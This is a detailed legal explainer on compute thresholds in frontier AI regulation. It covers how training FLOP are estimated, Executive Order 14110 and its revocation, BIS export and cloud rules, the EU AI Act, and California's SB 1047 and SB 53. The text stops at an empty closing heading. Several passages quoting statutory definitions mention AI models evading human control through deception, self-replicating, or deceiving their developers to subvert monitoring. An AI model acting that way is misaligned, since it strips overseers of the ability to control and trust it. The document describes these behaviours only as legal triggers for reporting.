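# Compute thresholds in frontier AI law: legal status and obligations

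## What a compute threshold counts, and when a rule binds

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, or an amount of computing power, above which a legal duty begins. Governments use these thresholds to decide which AI developers must report to an authority, publish a safety plan or ask for a licence. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which most American laws, including California's and New York's, have since copied. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, and American export rules apply a different measure to chips and data centres. The numbers are easy to confuse, and several of the best known are not binding on anyone in December 2026. A developer therefore first has to establish what a given number counts and what kind of legal document it appears in.

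### Estimating the operations in a training run

A large language model is made up of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes a large amount of text. Both the processing and the adjustments are done through arithmetic. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, defines one operation as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of the numbers involved are "floating-point" numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, so the unit is called a FLOP, for floating-point operation. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

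Nobody tallies them one at a time. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act.

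Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the usual American threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. Putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate the total for these models, sometimes by a lot. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models. For the rest, it gives a more general version, which multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each full pass.

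The Commission's other method lets a developer calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in the Commission's worked example. If 30,000 of them run at half their peak, the larger run takes about 94 days and the smaller one a little over nine. A cloud company can check the compute figure without learning how the model works.

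Both methods leave room for error. The guidelines let a provider use any method, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate and documents its assumptions. For the smaller run, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer this close to a threshold needs to either improve its estimate or act as if the law applies. The laws also differ on how much of the training after the main run counts toward the total, which can determine whether a borderline model crosses a threshold.

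### Total operations, cluster speed and chip performance

FLOP measures the total number of operations a computer performs, while FLOP per second measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

Even good sources sometimes mistake the threshold, which is a total number of operations, for a speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second". The plural "s" probably causes the confusion, and Heim and Koessler recommend writing FLOP without it. If California's threshold of 10^26 were a speed, reaching it would take around 100 billion H100 chips working at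 once, and the law would cover no one.

Some rules do count speed, which adds to the confusion. Executive Order 14110 separately required reporting of computing clusters with a peak speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that such a duty arises from merely possessing the machines, which the owner might use to train models or to run finished ones.

Export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which weights a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) opened case-by-case licence review to certain chips bound for China and Macau if, among other conditions, each has a TPP under 21,000. In November it added a control on data centres that serve customers headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, with the threshold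 at 12,000,000 TPP summed over many chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The weighting matters when comparing regimes because the Commission counts every training operation equally, whatever its precision. A chip that halves the bit length and doubles its speed keeps the same TPP but reaches a training threshold in half the time.

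The 30,000 H100s from the larger run show how far apart the measures are. Their operations add up day by day and pass 10^26 on about day 78. Their peak speed is roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per second from the day they are switched on, less than a third of the old executive order's cluster line, and it stays there however long they run. Their summed TPP is about 475 million, some forty times the new export line, before anyone has trained anything. (About 760 of these chips are enough to reach that line, and on their own they would need ten years to finish the larger run.)

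Laws use compute mostly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It also tracks what the developer spends on computing, so a high threshold spares small companies. And it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error in a fairly regular way, and lower error tends to bring broader abilities. The Commission adds that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which is convenient because either one alone can mislead. In its examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more operations to train than one with 3.8 billion, because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens. None of these authors thinks the measure is precise. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit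 imprecise", and Heim and Koessler want them used only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining which safeguards it needs. Critics reply that compute is becoming a weaker indicator of danger as training gets more efficient.

### Which documents bind, and who can undo them

The same number can appear in a statute, in a press release and in a bill that never passed.

A compute threshold in an unenacted bill binds nobody. Massachusetts S. 2630 contains the familiar 10^26 threshold, but legislators were still discussing the bill when CSIS closed its comparison in June 2026. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

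A statute binds everyone it covers from its effective date, which can be long after it is signed. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature can amend or repeal a statute, which normally takes months. A court can strike it down or block it, sometimes within weeks of a lawsuit, and Congress can displace a state statute by passing a federal one. A president cannot repeal a statute alone (Congressional Research Service, summarised in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*). So the December 2025 presidential order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws left those laws in place until a judge or Congress acts.

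Executive orders are much easier to undo. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that a later president can revoke it with a signature. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress can also cancel the effect of an order that rests on power it delegated, but only by passing a law. An order need not impose any duty on companies, either. The order released in June 2026, on giving the government early access to new models, set up a voluntary scheme for developers.

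Most of the detail in federal law comes from agency rules, and here the exact label matters. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lays out the sequence:

- A proposed rule announces what an agency plans and binds no one. The agency usually takes comments for 30 to 60 days, and may then change the plan or drop it.
- A final rule binds the people it covers, generally no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 for the most significant rules. To revoke one, the agency ordinarily has to propose the change and take comments again, which means months at best. A court can set the rule aside. Congress can void a new rule by a resolution that the president signs, or over a veto.
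- An interim final rule binds as soon as the agency publishes it, and the comments come afterwards. "Interim" makes it sound provisional, but a company has to comply from the first day.

The Treasury Department's final rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI has been in effect since 2 January 2025. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn summarise its thresholds, which are 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

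Most of this procedure does not apply to export rules, because the U.S. Code exempts nearly all export-control work from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements and the usual provisions for judicial review. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it has few other grounds for a challenge, and BIS can change a rule at any time. An interim final rule of 30 September 2025 lasted six weeks before a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended its amendments for a year from 10 November. The data-centre rule was in force on 19 November 2026, four days after BIS (2026) announced it, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

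Guidance explains what an agency thinks a law means. It creates no new duty, and the agency can change it without anyone else's approval. The EU's 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act itself, while the lower threshold of 10^23, which identifies general-purpose models, is only in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission acknowledges there that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it intends to base its enforcement on them, so a developer who ignores the lower threshold is relying on a court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

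An agency's announcement that it will not enforce a rule gives limited protection, because the rule remains law and the agency can change its mind. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and which required a licence for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during those eighteen months which parts of the rule were still valid.

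BIS can also tell one company by letter that a named transaction now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter binds only its recipient and takes effect on arrival. BIS can withdraw or replace it just as quickly, and the letter need not involve a threshold. An export directive of 12 June 2026 had a similarly narrow target. According to CSIS, it blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

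A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, and only to what its text requires. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Each company can leave on whatever terms its agreement allows.

The main thresholds stand as follows. "FLOP" in the table always means a training total.

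| Regime | Number | Unit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 (10^23 for mainly biological data) | FLOP | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 | FLOP per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | FLOP | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | FLOP | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
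| US AI Diffusion Rule, model weights | 10^26 | FLOP | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| US export rule, licence review for China and Macau | Under 21,000 | TPP of one chip | Final rule of January 2026; in force |
| US export rule, remote access to data centres | 12,000,000 | Summed TPP | Interim final rule; in force since 19 November 2026 |
| US outbound investment rule, prohibition | 10^25 (10^24 for mainly biological data) | FLOP | In force since January 2025 |
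| US outbound investment rule, notification | 10^23 | FLOP | In force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | FLOP | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | FLOP | Non-binding guidance |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | FLOP | In force since January 2026 |

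## Executive Order 14110: the federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created the first federal duty on AI developers to report to the government based on how much compute they used. The duty lasted just under fifteen months. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports, so developers did not have to report until Commerce asked.

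### The three thresholds

The reports were meant to cover "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that are useful in many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards to keep ordinary users from using those abilities.

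A developer cannot check most of that definition before training. The order therefore left the Secretary to set technical conditions, and supplied interim ones in the meantime:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as DNA or protein sequences) with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

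On a plain reading, the interim conditions based the reporting duty on the numerical thresholds alone, because they covered "any model" above the threshold. Counting integer operations meant that developers could not avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic. The order gives no reason for the much lower biological threshold, but models trained on biological sequence data are usually far smaller than general language models. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of sequence data takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just above that threshold.

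The cluster duty covered machines that could train a model above the main reporting threshold in roughly a month. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs get well below peak speed, and at 40 per cent use the same cluster would need 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. At that rate, it would pass the biological threshold in 42 minutes.

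Meeting one threshold does not mean meeting the other. The 30,000 H100 chips in the earlier example pass 10^26 operations without reaching the cluster speed threshold, so the developer would have had to report the model even though the chips' owner would not have had to report the cluster.

The order does not specify a bit length, so the number of chips that make a cluster reportable depends on which one is assumed. The European Commission uses a speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, which applies to 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a cluster reaches the threshold at about 101,000 chips. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use in training, so about 51,000 chips would be enough.

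### What developers had to disclose

The order required a company to describe its current and planned model training, including how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers. The company also had to state who owned and possessed the model weights and how it secured them. It had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and any measures it had taken in response.

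The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to share whatever results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The requirement covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had run no such tests apparently had no results to share. Cluster owners had to disclose only the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. Section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to stop a training run or demand changes to a model.

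Little is known about the companies' reports. According to BIS's proposed rule of September 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposal refers to companies that "completed the survey", so some evidently answered, but it does not identify them or give their number. The answers are confidential by law unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

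Companies may have had few finished models to report. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it wrote that 10^26 operations was more than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use". If so, the government probably learned more from the survey about companies' plans and security than about models already above the threshold.

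### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act, in title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer it, including for studies of whether the industrial base can support the national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

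Critics said that the order stretched the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long used the power to survey industrial sectors on matters such as employment, supply chains and production, which plainly bear on what the country can manufacture. Asking whether a commercial chatbot could help an amateur with a pathogen looks more like safety regulation, which Congress had not enacted for AI. If a technology qualifies merely because it may one day matter to defence, it is hard to see which industries would not. A survey also ends, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required companies to report every quarter with no end date. BIS gave the critics some support when it announced that proposal, describing the information as vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

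BIS argued for the reporting duty in its proposal. It cited the Act, which defines national defence to include homeland security, energy production and space, and treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of the country's ability to defend itself. BIS said that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that the government might need to make sure they can get the best models, which requires knowing who is building them. It said that safety tests and security measures also bear on supply, because the armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can tamper with. Finally, BIS argued that the defence industry has to prepare for adversaries who use these models to develop weapons.

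Most of this fits the statute reasonably well. The last argument is the weakest because it concerns what outsiders might do with a model and has little to do with what industry can supply. It also best explains the questions about biological weapons and self-replication. Still, Congress wrote the power broadly and left its use to the president's discretion, and the order required companies only to report information. A licence requirement on the same basis would have been much harder to defend. No court ruled on the order's legal basis before the revocation, so a future president trying the same approach would have no precedent either way.

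### The proposal for quarterly reports

The January 2024 survey was a one-time request. In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing it with a standing reporting duty and took comments until 11 October.

The proposal would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and non-profits were not exempt. Anyone in this group would have had to email BIS if they carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The deadlines would have been 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

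A company that planned in March to start a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in the order, and could have added others on safety, reliability or national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete a partial response, and seven days for each round of clarification. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that compliance would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year.

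The proposal also raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have mattered for developers who link several sites. Its measure of computing speed excluded "sparsity", a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and roughly doubles the advertised speed of an H100. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the usual formula for training compute. It left biological models for a separate survey.

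The order counted the compute used to train a model, while the BIS proposal counted the compute in a "training run". BIS defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's behaviour, but did not say whether compute from separate stages should be added together. A developer that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the main run and 0.3 × 10^26 on later training would have exceeded the order's threshold, but could have argued that neither run exceeded the proposal's.

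Some commenters wanted BIS to go further. In a comment on the reporting rule for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risks, Chaudhry (2024) recommended broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for company employees, and a chip registry.

### The proposal for cloud providers

A foreign developer can rent a cluster from an American cloud company instead of owning one. Commerce addressed this in a separate proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. It combined two duties with different legal origins, only one of which related to compute.

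The first was to check customers' identities. It came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. Cloud providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. They would have had to keep the verification records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify their procedures to Commerce each year. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar procedures, and a provider that found a reseller without them would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The duty would have had no minimum size and would have covered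 free trials.

The second duty, from Executive Order 14110, would have required a provider to tell Commerce when it knew, or should have known, that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed the training run.

The order's interim test for these models was narrower than its test for developers' own reports. It covered only models that required more than 10^26 operations and were also trained on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented those 30,000 H100s for three months would have met only the first condition, so the provider would not have had to report the training run. Under the proposal, Commerce would set the final numbers in later notices and could update them as the technology changed.

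Violations would have carried civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though Commerce acknowledged that most of them do not resell cloud services.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the plan's effects on businesses, users' privacy and national security. Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until allied countries had adopted matching rules. Waiting makes sense, because a customer could otherwise avoid a report by renting from a provider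 in a country without such rules. Companies had already warned Commerce in 2021 that restrictions on cloud accounts could drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

### The revocation and the two proposals since

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the interim thresholds and the instruction to Commerce to collect reports. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy. Federal policy has since relied mainly on voluntary testing.

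The revocation left in place the statutes behind the order and Trump's own 2021 order, the original basis for the cloud identity checks. BIS also kept its power to survey companies under the Defense Production Act, which it held under a separate order from 2012. However, most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The extension in force at the time of the revocation ran to 30 September 2025, so BIS's authority to send a survey under the Act after that date depends on a later renewal.

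Revoking an order also does not automatically withdraw the rules an agency has proposed under it. Months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed the reporting proposal under "Final Rule Stage" in its highlights from the bureau's spring 2025 agenda. This may have been an old entry that nobody had removed. The highlights do not include the cloud identity proposal, but they do include a different rule on the security of cloud products that is easy to confuse with it.

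The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priorities for BIS: a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, a process for copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. It includes neither of the 2024 proposals, but it covers only the most important planned rules.

Both proposals therefore appear dormant, with no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal, and neither is binding. Counsel can check for changes under their regulatory identification numbers, 0694-AJ55 for the developers' reports and 0694-AJ35 for the cloud rule. The cloud rule is more likely to return, since its identity checks have a separate legal basis and the idea still has support in Congress. A House bill, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would direct Commerce to require providers to verify their foreign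 customers, in order to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres.

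## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and SB 53 in force

California's legislature has passed two bills that use the 10^26 threshold from Executive Order 14110, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

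### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered developers that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

These developers and the companies that supplied their computing power would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

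In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether cost and computation should trigger regulation. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to California acting alone, and wrote that it could not wait for a catastrophe.

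His first objection applies equally to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The two bills differ mainly in what a developer must do after crossing it. SB 53 has no shutdown duty, and most of its requirements concern publishing and reporting.

### Counting operations under SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and is adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only predicts protein structures would probably not meet this definition, however much compute was used to train it. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models.

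The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

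9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The model is 10 per cent over the threshold, which it passed halfway through the reinforcement learning. Unlike the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, SB 53 leaves no room to argue that compute from separate training stages should not be added together.

The count continues after release. If the same developer had skipped the large reinforcement learning stage, released the model at 9 × 10^25 operations, and then improved it with updates of 3 × 10^24 operations each, the fourth update would have made it a frontier model. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to keep a running total for each model.

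The statute is less clear about what counts as computing "for" reinforcement learning. During this training, the model generates a great deal of text as it attempts tasks, and generating text does not by itself change any weights. The wording seems broad enough to include the computing used to generate that text, so excluding it would be risky for a model near the threshold. SB 53 also prescribes no method for estimating compute and, unlike the European Commission's guidelines, states no acceptable margin of error.

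### Who is a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. A company therefore comes under the law as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Planning such a run does not bring a company under the law, whereas the 2024 federal proposal would have covered training planned for the next six months.

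In the example above, the developer was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining if it planned the reinforcement learning from the start, but became one only later if it added that stage as an afterthought. Internal plans and budgets would be the obvious evidence of its intentions.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a half-trained model that has not reached that number does not yet meet the definition. Read literally, the duty to report incidents would therefore not apply to an accident with that model, even though its developer is already a frontier developer. A court might well reject this reading, but the text supports it.

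SB 53 does not exempt universities, non-profits or developers that give their models away. Its definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, so the law may cover companies based elsewhere, although a California court would still need jurisdiction over them.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so a frontier developer that earns $20 million is large if its parent company earns $2 billion. The revenue of an investor without control does not count. The test applies again each January. A developer with revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027, with no grace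 period.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many small companies build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If one of them takes a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more, does the company become a frontier developer?

The compute total for a modified model includes the original training run, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is itself a frontier model. One can therefore argue that the small company that fine-tuned it has in some sense trained a frontier model.

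But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The small company used 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, and the original developer used the rest. If the original developer's operations counted as the company's own, the quoted words would add almost nothing to the definition.

The rest of the statute also suggests that the small company is not covered. The legislature says in its findings that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models may need additional legislation in future. SB 53 also lacks the explicit tier for fine-tuners that SB 1047 had. This is the better reading, but it is still an interpretation, because the definition refers back to "the technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule on counting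 the original run. A company whose business depends on the answer should get a written opinion from counsel.

This reading leaves a gap because a frontier model may have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself.

### What developers owe

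Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury;
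- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith;
- allow its safety staff to report serious dangers and violations without retaliation, and tell them about this right.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on how it manages catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
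- summarise in each transparency report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under the framework;
- send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, with the same good-faith exception;
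- give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates to whoever used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers. SB 53 does not set a required level of safety for models, but it does require the company to follow its own framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the document vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

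Developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model to third parties, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own use, or shares it only with outside evaluators, does not have to publish one. If the company is a large developer, the state learns about that model mainly through the summaries of risk from internal use, which are exempt from public records requests. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

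Two definitions narrow the incident duty. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

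A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

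If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The statute does not specify whether a document that is 30 days late is one violation or 30. If it is one, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

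Smaller frontier developers owe the first set of duties, but SB 53's penalty section does not apply to them. Their employees can still sue over retaliation. The Attorney General can also use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices, against breaches of other statutes, though a smaller developer could reply that the legislature deliberately spared it from penalties.

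The whistleblower rules in SB 53 protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The criticism of these rules is fair, since an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not qualify. However, California's general whistleblower statute still protects that engineer when they report a violation of SB 53.

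Employees who qualify have fairly strong protection. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but the section does not mention journalists. An employee who sues has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the company's retaliation. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

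### Dates, the yearly review and federal standards

All of the developers' duties have applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) both give that date. The statute specifies no effective date, so the default applies, which for an ordinary California bill signed in September 2025 was 1 January 2026. The later dates given in some accounts may come from the statute's several deadlines of 1 January 2027, all of which fall on public bodies.

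From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both reports will omit names. A plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, is also due in January 2027 if the legislature has funded the work.

The Department of Technology's first yearly review of the definitions is also due by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, by amending the statute, so a developer should have some warning of a change.

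SB 53 lets developers follow federal standards instead of California's, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to meet the standard violates California law, even if the federal document is only voluntary guidance. The duties on frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblowers still apply. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal bill could affect developers more than anything California's agencies do.

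### The first eleven months

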